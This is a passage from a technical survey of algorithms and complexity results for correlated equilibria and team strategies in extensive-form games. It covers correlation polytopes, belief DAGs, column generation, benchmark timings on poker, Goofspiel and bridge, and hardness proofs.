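Starting with player 1 would not work. Suppose player 1 bets half the time with either card, and we then pair both high-card moves with "call" and both low-card moves with "fold". Player 2's probability of calling would have to be 1 to match the high-card entries and 0 to match the low-card entries.

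Player 2's information set has to come first because it is connected to two of player 1's, while each of those is connected only to it. Farina and Sandholm's algorithm follows this rule throughout the tree, splitting first at whichever of two connected sets has more connections at that point. The rule would fail only if both sets had more than one connection. If I were connected to J and J′, and J to I and I′, there would be three connections among four sets, which cannot happen in a triangle-free game. In the XOR game, every information set has two connections, so no order works.

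### Why no false corners remain

As noted in the 2008 section, the flow constraints are exact whenever every corner of the polytope they describe is a table of 0s and 1s. This is because the entries paired with the empty sequence in such a table give one pure plan for each player, and the flow constraints then force every other entry to be the product of the two players' entries. The table therefore belongs to a joint pure plan, which a mediator can recommend.

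Every corner of X ◁ʰ Y combines a corner of X with a scaled corner of Y. The construction starts from the single entry 1. At a corner, a split gives the whole of an entry to one action, so splitting a 0 or 1 creates no fractions. Adding 0s and 1s gives a whole number, and the flow constraints keep every entry at most 1. Every corner therefore consists of 0s and 1s.

### From the proof to a learning algorithm

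The same construction gives an algorithm for the contest between mediator and deviator. Each split gets a small learner of its own, which decides how to divide the entry. After every round, the algorithm works backwards through the construction and adds the cost of the new entries to the cost of the entry they came from. This is valid because the best choice of y does not depend on x:

min over x and y of [c(x) + h(x) · d(y)] = min over x of [c(x) + h(x) · min over y of d(y)],

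where c and d are linear costs and h(x) is never negative.

Farina and colleagues prove that the regret of the combined learner is at most the regret on X plus the largest value of h times the regret on Y. Entries never exceed 1, so the mediator's total regret is at most the sum of the small learners' regrets. For a single player's sequence form, the method reduces to counterfactual regret minimisation when each learner uses a standard rule called regret matching.

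They tested it on three versions of Battleship, using a machine with 16 GB of memory. Gurobi solved the linear program only for the smallest version, with 3.89 million relevant pairs, and ran out of memory on the other two. The learning algorithm handled all three using at most 2 GB, including the version with 111 million pairs that neither method had solved in the earlier comparison.

Farina and Sandholm then turned to two-player Goofspiel, where chance shuffles the prize cards and reveals them publicly. These are the sizes of the games, counting both players' information sets, and the times their program took to find the filling order:

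| Prize cards | Information sets | Relevant pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 430 | 3,300 | 2 ms |
| 4 | 17,000 | 270,000 | 1.1 s |
| 5 | 1.2 million | 36 million | 44 s |

With five cards, each player has about 700,000 sequences, which makes about 490 billion pairs. Only 36 million of these pairs are relevant, largely because sequences that follow different public cards never belong to the same path.

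On this largest game, Gurobi used 30 threads and about 200 GB of memory. It spent 90 minutes preparing the linear program and then more than 20 minutes on each step. The learning algorithm used one thread and less than 2 GB. After 4 minutes no player could gain more than 0.01 by deviating, and after 12 minutes no more than 0.001. Gurobi converged quickly once the steps began, so it is still attractive when high accuracy matters and memory is plentiful.

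However, both programs computed an arbitrary EFCE, while the new theorem is about the best one. The learning algorithm can also search for an EFCE with at least a given total payoff, so one could approach the best by raising the target, but these times do not measure how long that would take.

### A team's strategy is a correlation plan

*Connecting Optimal Ex-Ante Collusion in Teams to Extensive-Form Correlation* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2021) applied the correlation polytope to teams. A two-member team draws a pair of pure plans from a joint distribution, just as a mediator does for two players. The team's strategy can therefore be written as a correlation plan ξ, with an entry for each relevant pair of the teammates' sequences. A team needs no incentive constraints, so it can use any point of the polytope.

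The opponent plays alone and has perfect recall, so a sequence-form strategy y is enough to describe their play. The team's expected payoff is

Σ_z u(z) · ξ(σ₁(z), σ₂(z)) · y(σ_O(z)),

where u(z) is the team's payoff at leaf z times the probability of the chance moves leading there, and σ₁, σ₂ and σ_O are the three players' sequences at z. For a fixed ξ, the opponent's best response is a linear program, and duality turns it into constraints as in the zero-sum poker game. For each information set K of the opponent, a variable v(K) represents what the team can secure from K onwards. For every action at K, it must satisfy

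v(K) ≤ Σ_z u(z) ξ(σ₁(z), σ₂(z)) + Σ_L v(L).

The sums mean the same as in the program for the best EFCE, except that the opponent takes the deviator's place. The team maximises the corresponding value at the start of the game.

This linear program is small apart from the requirement that ξ lie in the correlation polytope. If the teammates' information sets are triangle-free, the flow constraints express that requirement exactly, and a TMECor takes polynomial time to compute. Farina and colleagues knew of no earlier result of this kind for teams in game trees.

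For this test, the opponent's moves count as chance moves. If an opponent chose the two bits in the XOR game, the four connections between the teammates would not change. Three-player Goofspiel is triangle-free wherever the opponent sits, because both teammates see the same prize cards and results. Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and liar's dice are not triangle-free, because each player has private cards or dice.

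### One teammate fixed, the other free

For games with triangles, Farina and colleagues work with semi-randomised plans, in which one teammate follows a fixed pure plan and the other randomises independently. Such a plan is a table that satisfies the flow constraints and has ξ(∅, τ) equal to 0 or 1 for every sequence τ of the fixed teammate. If ξ(∅, τ) is 0, the column for τ is zero. If it is 1, the column is a copy of the other teammate's strategy. The teammates can therefore play every such table. The 0-or-1 condition excludes tables they cannot play, such as the XOR table, which has entries of 1/2.

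Semi-randomised plans include joint pure plans as a special case, so their mixtures make up exactly the correlation polytope. Only one teammate's sequences need 0-or-1 variables, as in Farina and colleagues' earlier integer program.

A single semi-randomised plan can replace a lottery over a huge number of pure plans. In 12-card Kuhn poker, a teammate who randomises at all 48 information sets gives some probability to each of 2⁴⁸ pure plans. The team needs a shared coin only for what independent randomising cannot achieve. In the signalling game, one coin toss is enough.

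Farina and colleagues computed the best payoff a team can guarantee when it may mix only a few of these plans. These are some of the results when the opponent acts last:

| Game | 1 plan | 2 plans | 3 plans | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 12 cards | −0.0227 | −0.0153 | −0.0141 | −0.0140 |
| Goofspiel, 3 cards | 0.2389 | 0.2534 | 0.2534 | 0.2534 |
| Liar's dice, 3 faces | 0.2716 | 0.2840 | 0.2840 | 0.2840 |
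| Leduc, 3 ranks, 1 raise | 0.1461 | 0.1672 | 0.1910 | 0.2148 |
| Leduc, 2 ranks, 2 raises | 0.2609 | 0.3682 | 0.4703 | 0.5155 |

In Goofspiel, two plans are enough, although Celli and Gatti's general bound allows up to 1,630. Farina and colleagues describe two or three plans as near-optimal in all their games. That seems overstated for Leduc poker, where a team with three plans still misses about a tenth of the payoff.

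The column for one plan also helps with a question left open in the section on teams, because a single semi-randomised plan requires no shared coin and independent teammates can therefore guarantee the same payoffs. In 12-card Kuhn poker, they can limit their loss to 0.0227 per game. The approximate TME that Zhang, An and Černý computed for this game lost 0.055, so most of the advantage they found for correlation came from the approximation. A shared coin reduces the loss by at most 38%, rather than 74%.

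### Faster column generation

Semi-randomised plans also speed up column generation. To find the team's best reply, the algorithm first solves a linear program with only the flow constraints. If the solution is a semi-randomised plan, it is a best reply. Otherwise, the algorithm solves the integer program.

In Goofspiel, the integer program never ran, as expected in a triangle-free game. Results varied in the other games. In Leduc poker, the linear program was enough 1,346 times out of 1,364 with two ranks, but only 20 times out of 191 with three. These games therefore have false corners, but in some of them the search rarely ends at one.

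The algorithm also starts with a list of plans taken from 1,000 rounds of self-play. This cut the time for three-faced liar's dice from about four minutes to 72 seconds, although it slowed down the two-rank Leduc game. With this head start, four threads and the opponent acting last, the running times were:

| Game | New algorithm | Column generation of 2018 | Fictitious team-play, within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
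| Kuhn, 4 cards | 0.001 s | 27 s | 38 min |
| Kuhn, 12 cards | 5 s | Over 6 h | Over 6 h |
| Goofspiel, 3 cards | 1.2 s | 30 min | 2 h 2 min |
| Liar's dice, 3 faces | 72 s | Over 6 h | Over 6 h |
| Leduc, 3 ranks, 1 raise | 2 min 23 s | Over 6 h | Over 6 h |
| Leduc, 4 ranks, 1 raise | 67 min | Over 6 h | Over 6 h |
| Liar's dice, 4 faces | Over 6 h | Over 6 h | Over 6 h |

On Goofspiel, the new algorithm was about 1,500 times as fast as the 2018 column generation algorithm. It was also about twice as fast as Zhang, An and Černý's algorithm on 12-card Kuhn poker and 34 times as fast on three-rank Leduc poker, based on the times they reported from a different machine. That Leduc game has 6,477 leaves. They reported 249,480 but have since confirmed that their count was too high.

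In the 2021 algorithm, each entry on the list is a complete pair of strategies. Zhang, Farina and colleagues later improved the method by storing the two strategies separately, so that the linear program can keep either one and choose a new strategy for the partner. The program stays linear because one factor in every product is fixed, and each entry covers many more correlation plans. The change made the search faster in almost all the games they tested, in some by a factor of more than 100.

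The same method also applies to mediators in two-player games with triangles. The mixture of plans must now satisfy the incentive constraints, and the initial list may not contain enough plans to make this possible. The algorithm therefore begins by reducing the largest gain from any deviation. Once that gain reaches zero, some mixture of the listed plans is an equilibrium, and the algorithm then looks for the best one. Finding each new plan may still require solving an integer program, so the running time has no polynomial bound.

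## 2022 to 2026: describing the polytopes by graphs of shared beliefs

Column generation builds up a strategy one plan at a time, and nobody can tell in advance how many plans it will need. The alternative is to describe the whole polytope exactly, using extra variables. Avis and Tiwary's theorem rules out a short description in general, but not for teams whose members know nearly the same things. *Team Belief DAG* (Zhang, Farina and Sandholm, 2023), first released in 2022, gives a description whose length grows exponentially only with the information that teammates do not share. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a network of one-way links in which no path returns to its starting point.) Carminati and colleagues published the full account in May 2026.

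### A coordinator who sees only what everybody sees

We can think of two colluding poker players as following a coordinator who sees the bets but neither player's cards. Because the coordinator doesn't know a player's card, they give an instruction for every possible card, such as "bet with a king, otherwise fold", and the player follows the part that fits. If the player then bets, the coordinator knows that the card is a king. The players don't need to communicate during the game, because the team draws the coordinator's whole plan beforehand and each player follows it alone.

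This coordinator relies only on information that every teammate will have later, so they never forget anything, unlike the single player who replaced the team in the results of the 1990s.

The connectivity graph links two nodes at the same depth of the tree if some information set of the team contains both, or contains a descendant of each. In the second case, the player who moves now may be able to tell the two nodes apart, but a teammate who moves later will not. A belief is a connected set of nodes in this graph.

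At each belief, the coordinator chooses a prescription, which is one action for every information set that overlaps the belief. Only some of the next nodes remain possible after this choice. If links connect all of these nodes, they form the next belief. If the nodes fall into several connected pieces, the whole team learns which piece contains the true node (an observation), and each piece is a new belief. The construction assumes that all nodes in an information set have the same depth, so players always know how many moves have been made.

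### The signalling game as a graph

In the signalling game, the sender sees a bit and announces a bit, and the teammate and the opponent then guess the original one. Write 01 for the node where the original bit is 0 and the announcement is 1. The teammate cannot tell 00 from 10, or 01 from 11, so each of these pairs has a link. The sender's two nodes also have a link, because both can lead to the set with 00 and 10. They therefore form one belief, with four prescriptions:

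| Prescription for the sender | Nodes still possible | Next beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the true bit | 00, 11 | {00} and {11} |
| Announce the opposite bit | 01, 10 | {01} and {10} |
| Always announce 0 | 00, 10 | {00, 10} |
| Always announce 1 | 01, 11 | {01, 11} |

After the first prescription, the announcement tells the teammate the original bit. After the third, it tells the teammate nothing.

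Let w_true, w_opp, w_0 and w_1 be the probabilities of the four prescriptions, and let x(B, g) be the probability that the coordinator reaches belief B and tells the teammate to guess g. As in the sequence form, the probabilities count only the team's own choices. They must be nonnegative and satisfy

w_true + w_opp + w_0 + w_1 = 1
x({00}, 0) + x({00}, 1) = w_true
x({11}, 0) + x({11}, 1) = w_true
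x({01}, 0) + x({01}, 1) = w_opp
x({10}, 0) + x({10}, 1) = w_opp
x({00, 10}, 0) + x({00, 10}, 1) = w_0
x({01, 11}, 0) + x({01, 11}, 1) = w_1.

Two routes lead to the position where the bit, the announcement and the teammate's guess are all 0. The team's contribution to the probability of that position is x({00}, 0) + x({00, 10}, 0). A tree would need a separate copy of the position for each route, while the graph needs only one.

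The shared coin from the section on teams corresponds to w_true = w_opp = 1/2, with the teammate guessing 0 at {00} and {01}, and 1 at {10} and {11}. The teammate therefore guesses differently at 00 and 10, although both nodes belong to one information set. The teammate can do this because no single plan reaches both {00} and {10}, and the teammate knows which plan the team drew.

In general, the coordinator's probabilities start at 1 and satisfy

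Σ_p x(p) = Σ_a x(B, a)

at every belief B, where p ranges over the links into B and a over its prescriptions. The sequence form has the same equations with only one link into each information set. If a player has perfect recall, no belief overlaps two of their information sets, so a prescription is just an action. After the removal of redundant nodes, the graph is then exactly the sequence form.

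The equations are exact for teams because two beliefs that a single plan can reach are never linked and never overlap. An information set therefore intersects at most one of them and gets only one instruction. The sequence form could not express this requirement in the clause game, where it allowed x to be true for one clause and false for another. In the belief graph, all the clauses for which player 1 names x lead to one belief, where a single prescription sets x. But if shared variables link the clauses, the clauses also form one belief, which has 3ⁿ prescriptions when there are n clauses of three literals each.

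The new method uses observations, whereas two earlier methods from 2022 used public states, which are the connected components of the whole connectivity graph. Public states don't account for what the team's own plan has already ruled out. Suppose six nodes are linked in a chain, and the team's plan reaches either the first, third and fifth nodes or the other three. With public states, the coordinator must choose actions for three nodes jointly. Observations separate these nodes into three beliefs, because the nodes that linked them are no longer possible. In a related example with 16 initial chance moves, the graph had about 1,000 edges with observations and 30 million with public states.

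### How large the graph gets

The information complexity k measures how differently informed the teammates can be. Each node in a public state contributes the most recent information set of every teammate, including the set that contains the node itself if the team moves there. k is the largest number of different information sets contributed by the nodes of any one public state. In the signalling game, the public state with 00 and 10 contributes the sender's two information sets and one of the teammate's, so k = 3.

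In Texas hold'em with two players against two, the betting and the cards on the table are public. Each player can hold 1,326 different pairs of private cards, so k is at most 2,652.

Carminati and colleagues show that the graph has at most |H|(b + 1)^(k+1) edges, where |H| is the number of nodes in the game tree and b is the largest number of actions. Each public state P contains at most k information sets. For each of these, a joint pure plan either never leads there or chooses one of at most b actions. There are therefore at most (b + 1)^k combinations, and each determines which nodes in P the team can reach and what it does there.

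For a given combination, the coordinator's beliefs in P do not overlap, so there are at most |P| of them. Their prescriptions lead to at most b|P| next nodes. Each prescription has one incoming edge and at most one outgoing edge for each of those nodes, so each combination adds at most (b + 1)|P| edges. Each node of the tree lies in exactly one public state, so summing over all public states gives the bound.

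The bound can be loose. For the public state with 00 and 10, it is 3³ = 27 combinations, but only six pairs of a belief and a prescription occur.

If players remember all their team's actions, as in poker, one can split each choice into a series of yes-or-no decisions without increasing k. The exponential factor then falls to 3^k. For hold'em, 3^k still has 1,266 digits, so a k that is small relative to the game tree does not make the full game tractable.

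### Why a graph and not a tree

Another option is to give the coordinator an ordinary game tree, which Carminati and colleagues call the belief game. Three moves replace each move of the original game. The two teams' coordinators each choose a prescription, and then chance moves. The information sets record the full history of prescriptions and beliefs, so both coordinators have perfect recall. Every plan in the original game corresponds to a plan in the belief game with the same payoffs, and any algorithm for two-player zero-sum games can solve the belief game.

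The drawback of the belief game is its size, which for a game of depth d is at most b^(2kd+d) nodes and for some games at least b^(2k(d−4)). The depth appears in the exponent because the belief game repeats everything that follows a belief for each route to it. If we chain copies of the signalling game, starting each at a particular leaf of the previous one, the belief game grows exponentially with the number of copies, while the graph of shared beliefs grows only linearly.

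Three-player Kuhn poker with eight cards has 8,401 nodes. Its belief game has 618 million nodes, while the graph for the two-player team has 1.8 million vertices and 15.6 million edges. In three-faced liar's dice, the belief game has 71 million nodes and the team's graph has about 92,000 vertices.

### Learning on the graph

Counterfactual regret minimisation needs few changes to run on the graph. Each belief has a small learner that divides probability among the prescriptions. On the way down, the algorithm sums the probability arriving at a belief along all its incoming links and splits the total in the learner's proportions. On the way up, it passes the belief's value back along every incoming link. Each belief needs only one learner because the payoffs after a belief do not depend on how the team reached it.

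With payoffs between −1 and 1, the average strategies after T rounds are an equilibrium up to an error of order

|H| · √(k log b / T).

The number of rounds is therefore polynomial in the size of the game. The exponential part of the running time comes from each round, which takes time proportional to the number of edges. The guarantee is also very loose. Ignoring constants, the bound for reaching an error of 0.01 in eight-card Kuhn poker is about 8 trillion rounds.

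Actual convergence is much faster. Carminati and colleagues ran a modern variant of the algorithm on games with two players against one, and compared it with column generation. These are the times to come within 0.1% of the payoff range:

| Game | Tree nodes | k | Edges in team's graph | Building the graph | Learning | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 6 cards | 3,001 | 12 | 337,000 | 1.0 s | 0.03 s | 0.14 s |
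| Kuhn, 8 cards | 8,401 | 16 | 15.6 million | 66 s | 4.7 s | 0.23 s |
| Kuhn, 12 cards | 33,001 | 24 | – | Out of memory | – | 0.84 s |
| Leduc, 3 ranks, 1 bet | 12,688 | 6 | 49,000 | 0.5 s | 0.02 s | 25 s |
| Leduc, 5 ranks, 1 bet | 98,606 | 10 | 3.5 million | 16 s | 1.2 s | 7 min 23 s |
| Leduc, 2 ranks, 5 bets | 1.3 million | 4 | 4.2 million | 18 s | 11 s | Over 6 h |
| Liar's dice, 4 faces | 524,000 | 8 | 13.7 million | 63 s | 23 s | 3 h 19 min |

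The size of the tree matters far less than k. The graph method solves a Leduc game with more than a million nodes in half a minute, but runs out of memory on a Kuhn game with 33,000. Column generation has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, since it writes down only the prescriptions it uses.

The 2023 paper reported only the learning times, not the time taken to build the graph. In eight-card Kuhn poker, using the graph is slower by a factor of 20 on learning time alone, and by about 300 when building time is included. The gains in Leduc poker and liar's dice remain large with building time included. The graph also works for games between two teams. In six-player liar's dice with two-faced dice and three players on each side, building the graph took 11 seconds and learning took less than two.

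### What a mediator has to add

A team's payoff depends only on the leaves its plans reach, but a mediator must also know what would happen if somebody disobeyed. In the job application, suppose the mediator tells both types of applicant to send the generic letter. If they obey, no eager letter arrives, so a team's belief graph would contain no decision about eager letters after this prescription. But a weak applicant could send one anyway, and whether that benefits the applicant depends on what the mediator has told the company to do with eager letters.

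Zhang and colleagues, in their work on the best correlated equilibria, solve this by marking nodes with the deviations that led to them. A marked node might be "weak applicant, told to send the generic letter, sent the eager one". Beliefs are now sets of marked and unmarked nodes, and a prescription covers every player except one who has deviated and so gets no further advice. The plan must therefore include the company's decision about eager letters, even if only a deviator would send one.

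The marks depend on the kind of equilibrium. For an EFCE, a mark records the information set where the player deviated and the move they rejected. For an EFCCE, it records only the information set, since the player refuses before hearing the move. For an NFCCE, it records only which player refused at the start. The probabilities on the resulting network, called the correlation DAG, give every entry of the correlation plan that the incentive constraints use, so a linear program over the DAG finds the best equilibrium for any number of players.

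Here k counts the private states of all players within a public state, where a private state consists of the information sets a player has passed through and the actions they took. Ignoring polynomial factors, the number of edges is at most

(b + 1)^k for NFCCE
(b + d − 2)^k for EFCCE
(bd)^k for EFCE.

Each base counts the possibilities for one private state. For an NFCCE, the plan either does not lead there or chooses one of b actions. For an EFCCE, the player may also have deviated at one of up to d − 2 earlier information sets. For an EFCE, each of those deviations has up to b versions, one for each move the player might have rejected. If all actions are public, using yes-or-no decisions reduces the NFCCE bound to 3^k and the EFCCE bound to d^k, but does not improve the EFCE bound.

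The correlation DAG can be exponentially large even in two-player games without chance moves. For those games, the 2008 description of the correlation polytope by von Stengel and Forges is short and exact, so the DAG does not replace it.

### Two uses for every plan on the list

For games with a large k, Zhang and colleagues developed the two-sided column generation mentioned in the previous section. From the stored pairs of strategies m₁ and m₂, the linear program can form any mixture

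ξ = Σ (λ₁ · μ₁ ⊗ m₂ + λ₂ · m₁ ⊗ μ₂),

where the sum runs over the pairs, the weights λ₁ and λ₂ add up to one over the whole list, and ⊗ means that the two players draw independently. The program chooses μ₁ and μ₂ anew for every pair, with each weight multiplied into its new strategy to form a single variable.

In Chicken, for example, suppose the list has only one entry, in which both drivers yield. Half the time, the program can keep the column driver's "yield" and let the row driver toss a coin, and the other half it can swap their roles. This gives (Yield, Yield) probability 1/2 and each of the two cells with one daring driver probability 1/4, which is the best correlated equilibrium. A method that stores finished plans needs at least two entries for this, because the drivers' actions in the mixture are not independent.

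Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on two-player games with a limit of 64 GB of memory. To get a benchmark outside the reach of the 2008 program, they designed a ride-sharing game. Two drivers start at random places on a road network and race to serve requests. They see each other only when they are at the same or neighbouring points, and if they arrive at a request together, neither earns anything. The platform gives directions but cannot enforce them. The following times are for the best EFCE:

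| Game | k | Linear program of 2008 | One-sided column generation | Two-sided column generation | Correlation DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship, 2 × 2, 2 rounds | 8 | 0.3 s | 37 min | 2 min | 0.2 s |
| Sheriff, bribes up to 3, 3 rounds | 12 | 6.5 s | Over 6 h | Over 6 h | 2.5 s |
| Battleship, 3 × 2, 3 rounds | 12 | Out of memory | Over 6 h | Out of memory | 1 min 55 s |
| Battleship, 3 × 2, 4 rounds | 12 | Out of memory | Out of memory | Out of memory | 57 min |
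| Ride-sharing, map 1, 3 steps | 40 | Not exact | Over 6 h | 12 min 31 s | Out of memory |
| Ride-sharing, map 2, 3 steps | 44 | Not exact | Over 6 h | 6 min 35 s | Out of memory |

The old linear program solved the Sheriff game in 6.5 seconds, so the speedup over the best earlier method is less than threefold. The figure of more than six hours that Zhang and colleagues mention is for column generation. The memory savings matter more than the speedup because they make the larger Battleship games feasible to solve. In the ride-sharing games, two-sided column generation is the only method that finishes. Because k is easy to compute, one can choose the method before starting.

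The correlation DAG also made it practical to compute the best equilibria of some three-player games for the first time. In five-card Kuhn poker, computing the EFCE that is best for a given player took 80 seconds and a graph with 4.1 million edges.

Two-sided column generation also helps teams. Zhang and colleagues modelled the end of a hand of bridge, when each player has three cards left and the dummy's cards are face up. The two defenders form a team against the declarer, and the game has 1,680 possible deals and 379,008 leaves. With k = 141, the belief graph did not fit in memory. One-sided column generation did not finish in six hours, while the two-sided version came within 0.5% of the payoff range in 53 minutes.

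The defenders can expect to win about 0.57 tricks out of three. Many bridge programs analyse endings as though all cards were face up, which gives 0.66. Even with three cards left in each hand, the players' uncertainty about each other's hands changes the value by almost a tenth of a trick.

### What no description can avoid

Adding a second team makes the problem harder in principle. Against a single opponent, computing the value of a TMECor or a TME is NP-complete. Between two teams, Carminati and colleagues prove that computing the TMECor value is complete for Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if each satisfiability question it asks is answered in a single step. They prove the upper bound using the ellipsoid method, with an integer program as the separation test. Computing the TME value is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, which contains questions of the form "is there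 an x such that every y has this property?" Researchers believe Σ₂ᴾ is strictly larger than Δ₂ᴾ, so a shared coin probably makes the two-team problem easier.

The bounds on the graphs raise the question of whether the exponential part could depend on k alone. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or in the class FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a polynomial in the input size, where f may grow arbitrarily fast. The bound |H|(b + 1)^(k+1) does not have this form, because b can grow with the game.

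Carminati and colleagues show that b cannot be removed, assuming the standard conjecture that FPT ≠ W[1]. Their proof uses the problem of finding a clique, a group of m points in a network that are all linked to each other. This problem belongs to the class W[1], and the conjecture implies that no algorithm solves it in time f(m) times a polynomial.

The proof turns a network into a game for two teammates. Chance gives each of them a private number from 1 to m, and each names a point in the network. They win if they name the same point when their numbers are equal, or two linked points when their numbers differ. They can win every time exactly when the network has a clique of size m. Given such a clique, they can number its points from 1 to m in advance, and each can name the point that matches their private number.

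The game has only 2m information sets, so k is at most 2m, but b is the number of points in the network. An algorithm without the dependence on b would therefore find cliques in time f(m) times a polynomial.

For EFCE and EFCCE, Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result even when b = 2. In their game, a player chooses at each opportunity whether to continue or leave, and the number of the opportunity at which the player leaves identifies a point. If player 1 leaves, the game ends before player 2 moves, so obedient play never reveals both choices. But the incentive constraints must cover the case where player 1 is told to leave but stays, so the correlation plan must include the joint probability that player 1's advice names one point and player 2's names another. Maximising a suitable linear function of these probabilities finds a clique.

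An NFCCE needs no such entries, so its bound does not depend on the depth of the game. The result concerns arbitrary linear functions over the correlation polytope. It does not rule out a method that finds the best EFCE without describing the polytope, though Zhang and colleagues know of none.

Carminati and colleagues also gave a more precise lower bound, but its basis no longer holds. They assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which deciding whether a formula with n variables and three literals per clause is satisfiable takes time at least exponential in n. They used a version of Chu and Halpern's game in which the player who sets the truth values moves first, so that k = n. An algorithm that solved such games in time 2^o(k) times a polynomial, where o(k) is any function that grows more slowly than k, would have contradicted the hypothesis.

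In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (2026) published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The argument for the lower bound therefore no longer works. The refutations do not provide a 2^o(k) algorithm for team games in general, and these games remain NP-hard.

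Part of the bound still holds if FPT ≠ W[1]. A running time of 2^o(k) times a polynomial is a special case of f(k) times a polynomial, which the clique game rules out under that assumption for games with unlimited numbers of actions. The clique game does not apply to games with a fixed number of actions, so for those, the results of Carminati and colleagues no longer exclude an algorithm much faster than the belief graph.

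The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that FPT ≠ W[1], so its refutation removes one argument for that conjecture. The refutation does not show that the two classes are equal, because the implication runs in one direction only. A fast satisfiability algorithm also does not directly give a fast algorithm for finding cliques. In a network with N points, m log₂ N bits are enough to name m of them, but expressing which pairs are linked in three-literal clauses can take about as many extra variables as there are pairs. An algorithm that is subexponential in that number may still take far longer than f(m) times a polynomial in N.

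## 2025 and 2026: the complexity of the best equilibrium

NP-hardness sets only a lower limit on how hard a problem is. The clause game shows that a program for finding the best EFCE could also decide satisfiability, but the best EFCE might still be much harder to find than a satisfying assignment. Cheval and colleagues settled how hard the problem is for nearly every kind of equilibrium in a paper released in July 2025 and revised a year later. They study the threshold problem, which is to decide whether some equilibrium of a given kind reaches a given total payoff, in games with perfect recall and any number of players.

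### Nash equilibria: few unknowns, multiplied together

By Kuhn's theorem, one probability per action describes any player's strategy. The probability of reaching a leaf is a product of such numbers, so every player's expected payoff is a polynomial in them. Cheval and colleagues write the threshold problem as a system of polynomial equations and inequalities:

- The probabilities at each information set are nonnegative and add up to one.
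- For each player, extra variables bound the payoff of a best response, like the dual variables in the small poker game.
- Each player's payoff is at least that bound.
- The total payoff is at least the threshold.

The system is only polynomially larger than the tree, so the problem is in ∃R, the complexity class of the existential theory of the reals. It is also ∃R-hard, because a one-shot game can be written as a tree in which the players move in turn without seeing each other's moves, and the threshold problem for three-player one-shot games is ∃R-hard. The threshold problem for Nash equilibria with three players is therefore ∃R-complete in both extensive-form and one-shot games.

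With two players, the problem is NP-complete, and the linear complementarity problem from the 1990s shows why a "yes" answer has a short proof. The proof consists of a choice of which side holds in each either-or condition, which means 82 choices in the 20-card game. Once these are fixed, a linear program can check the rest, because all the remaining conditions are linear. This includes the conditions on payoffs, since player 1's equilibrium payoff equals the dual value eᵀu.

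### A short proof that a good EFCE exists

One can prove that a good EFCE exists by writing down the mediator's lottery, that is, the joint plans and their probabilities. A lottery that uses exponentially many joint plans can't be checked in polynomial time, but Cheval and colleagues show that a short lottery with the same payoffs always exists.

They first reduce the number of quantities that the lottery has to reproduce. For two players, these are the entries of the correlation plan, one for each relevant pair of sequences. The obvious extension to more players, which takes one sequence per player and requires every two of them to form a relevant pair, can produce far too many combinations. Suppose 20 players move one after another, and each can continue or end the game. The tree has only 41 nodes, but each player has three sequences (no move, "continue" and "end"). One path passes through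 all the players' information sets, so all 3²⁰ combinations qualify, about 3.5 billion.

Payoffs and incentives depend on very few of them. To compute payoffs, we need the combination of sequences that leads to each leaf. To test whether player i gains by disobeying the recommendation a at information set I, we also need, for each leaf after I, the probability that the mediator recommends a to player i and gives the other players plans that allow play to reach that leaf. In the 20-player game, this comes to at most 251 numbers.

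The second step uses Carathéodory's theorem. Every point of a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners, and in d dimensions d + 1 corners are enough. Here each joint pure plan gives a list of 251 zeros and ones, and a lottery over joint plans gives a weighted average of these lists. A lottery over at most 252 joint plans can therefore reproduce all 251 averages, which preserves every payoff and every incentive to deviate.

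In any game, the number of joint plans needed is polynomial in the size of the tree. A proof only has to list the plans, since a linear program can find their probabilities. The threshold problem for EFCE is therefore in NP and, by the 2008 hardness result, NP-complete. Cheval and colleagues note that combining Zhang and colleagues' work on mediators and on teams gives the same upper bound indirectly.

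The argument also covers EFCCE and NFCCE, with a small change in what the mediator's numbers record about the deviator. For EFCCE, the numbers record only that the player's recommendations led to I, because the player refuses before hearing the next recommendation. For NFCCE, they record nothing about the deviator's plan.

### The agent form is hard even without chance

In the agent form (AFCE), a deviating player changes one move and then obeys again. Cheval and colleagues prove that finding the best AFCE of a two-player game without chance moves is NP-hard, which answers a question von Stengel and Forges asked in 2008. Von Stengel and Forges's linear program solves the same problem efficiently for EFCE, even though EFCE allows more deviations.

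Their game starts from a logical formula and has two players, whom we can call the spoiler and the solver:

1. The spoiler either ends the game or picks a clause.
2. After picking a clause, the spoiler names one of its literals.
3. The solver hears only the variable in that literal and sets it to true or false.

If the spoiler ends the game, or if the named literal is true, the solver gets 2 and the spoiler gets −1. Otherwise both get 0. The total payoff is at most 1, and the question is whether an AFCE reaches that maximum.

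If some assignment satisfies the formula, the mediator recommends that assignment to the solver and tells the spoiler to end the game. For each clause, the spoiler's envelope contains a literal that the assignment makes true. A spoiler who picks a clause anyway must then follow the recommendation in that clause's envelope, and still gets −1.

If no assignment satisfies the formula, every joint plan recommends a false literal for at least one clause. In a lottery with a total of 1, the spoiler always gets −1. By switching to such a clause, the spoiler gets 0 with positive probability and never less than −1, so the lottery is not an AFCE.

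The spoiler's unopened envelopes make this problem hard. Whether the spoiler gains by picking a clause depends on how the literals in those envelopes match the solver's truth values, although obedient players never reach any clause. The 2008 correlation plan has no entries for these combinations of literals and truth values. An EFCE doesn't need them, because a spoiler who disobeys gets no further advice and can name any literal.

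The same proof covers the coarse agent form (AFCCE), in which a player decides before hearing the recommendation whether to change a move. Both versions are also in NP by the Carathéodory argument, so they are NP-complete.

### A lottery over a million plans

In an NFCE, players know their whole plan when they decide whether to obey it. The incentive constraints then involve a separate set of numbers for every plan, so d is exponentially large and Carathéodory's theorem no longer guarantees a short list. Cheval and colleagues construct a game in which no short list exists.

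In a simplified version with 20 bits, one player, the writer, chooses the bits, and each bit has its own guesser. Chance picks one of 210 checks with equal probability. The writer learns only which bit the check concerns and writes a 0 or a 1. The bit's value is hidden from the guesser who moves next, but the guesser knows which check it is. There are two kinds:

- In 190 knowledge checks, one for each pair of bits, the guesser of the later bit must name the earlier one. The group passes if the answer is right.
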